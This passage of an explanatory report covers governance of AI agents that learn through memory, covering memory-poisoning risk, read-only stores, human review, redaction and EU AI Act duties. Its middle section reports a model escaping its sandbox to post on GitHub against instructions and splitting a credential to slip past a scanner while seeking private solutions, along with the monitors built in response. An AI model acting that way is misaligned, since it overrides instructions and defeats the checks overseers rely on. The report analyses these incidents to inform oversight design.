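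The history doesn't stop a bad lesson from taking effect. By default, agents can write to a store, and their changes reach other sessions that share it. Anthropic warns that an attacker's text could enter memory this way and that later sessions would treat it as trusted. An honest mistake could spread the same way, so one conversation about a returning passenger could affect others across the airline.

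Developers can prevent this by making a store read-only, which the file system enforces. An airline could connect every conversation to a read-only store of approved lessons and a new, empty store for notes. The agent could use its notes for the rest of that conversation, and a reviewer would later copy the good ones into the approved store. No note would affect another passenger until somebody had read it. The service allows up to eight stores per session, so different departments could own the lessons about refunds and baggage.

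Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, in research preview, also reviews past sessions for patterns and reorganises an agent's memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights in a separate store, leaving the original unchanged. The new memories can take effect automatically or wait for a person to review the changes, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). An airline should choose human review and compare the two stores, because a merged lesson may omit a condition that was in one of the originals.

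Developers can also remove sensitive text from old memory versions. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes how to do this and documents a field that identifies who performed an operation. The airline may need to erase a passenger's medical details from a lesson, but a careless or dishonest employee could also erase the wording that caused a violation. Few people should be able to redact memory, and someone else should check what they remove.

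At least one commercial product records every version of what an agent has learned and lets people review some changes. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft reports how review affects the rate of policy violations.

### What two AI companies noticed and changed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work by itself for long periods. During limited use, OpenAI noticed behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's own instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it, then posted its results on GitHub.

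In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it while the program ran. A check that examined each step separately could miss this. OpenAI concluded that it also had to check what a sequence of actions was working towards.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. To test the changes, the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

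OpenAI then restored limited access under monitoring. In its post of 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI acknowledges that the first version interrupted users unnecessarily, but the post gives no detection rate or number of false alerts. Replays are also an imperfect test, because the model doesn't always attempt the same action again.

The case supports resuming cautiously after a stop, but an airline would have to change who makes that decision. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user who set the task decides whether to continue. In customer service, that user is the passenger, who may want the refund that caused the alert, so a supervisor would have to decide instead.

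Much less is known about the internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen don't explain the cause or describe what Meta changed. Nobody caught the exposure for two hours, which illustrates why someone on duty needs the authority to stop an agent immediately.

Neither account shows that lessons from an agent's own reflections caused the problem. OpenAI attributes its incidents to the model's persistence and to poor recall of instructions during long tasks, and it responded partly by retraining the model.

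### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An agent that screens an airline's job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that handles its refunds probably would not.

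These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", but it uses the phrase for systems and doesn't limit learning to changes in a model's weights. A company would be unwise to assume that an agent with a growing memory falls outside these provisions because its model stays fixed.

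Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. Reflection can create such a loop. For example, a recruitment agent might reject several applicants with career breaks, write a note that such applicants are rarely suitable, and then treat its own decisions as evidence against the next one. Independent review and a limit on what the agent may learn would both address this risk.

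Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to complete a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

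A provider might therefore state that the recruitment agent may learn where to find information in an application, but not which applicants to prefer. The documentation could specify a fixed test after every memory change, an acceptable range of results, and an automatic return to the earlier memory if the results fall outside that range. It's uncertain whether regulators would accept such limits as a description of the changes, because nobody can list the lessons an agent will write in advance. A provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by freezing memory between releases and assessing each new version.

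The Act also divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that substantially modifies the system can take on the provider's duties as well.

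IBM presents Guardium's timeline as evidence for compliance with the Act. The timeline could help a deployer show what the agent did and who approved it, but it wouldn't show that anyone had the training or authority to stop the agent, or that the provider had dealt with feedback loops.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for an agent that learns, because a lesson can stay in memory for years. If the recruitment agent wrote its note about career breaks in January and the company deleted the logs in July, a reviewer in September could read the note but not the cases behind it. The company should keep a lesson's source records for as long as the agent can use the lesson, and long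 enough afterwards to investigate complaints. Where privacy rules require earlier deletion, the company should retire the lesson when it deletes the records.
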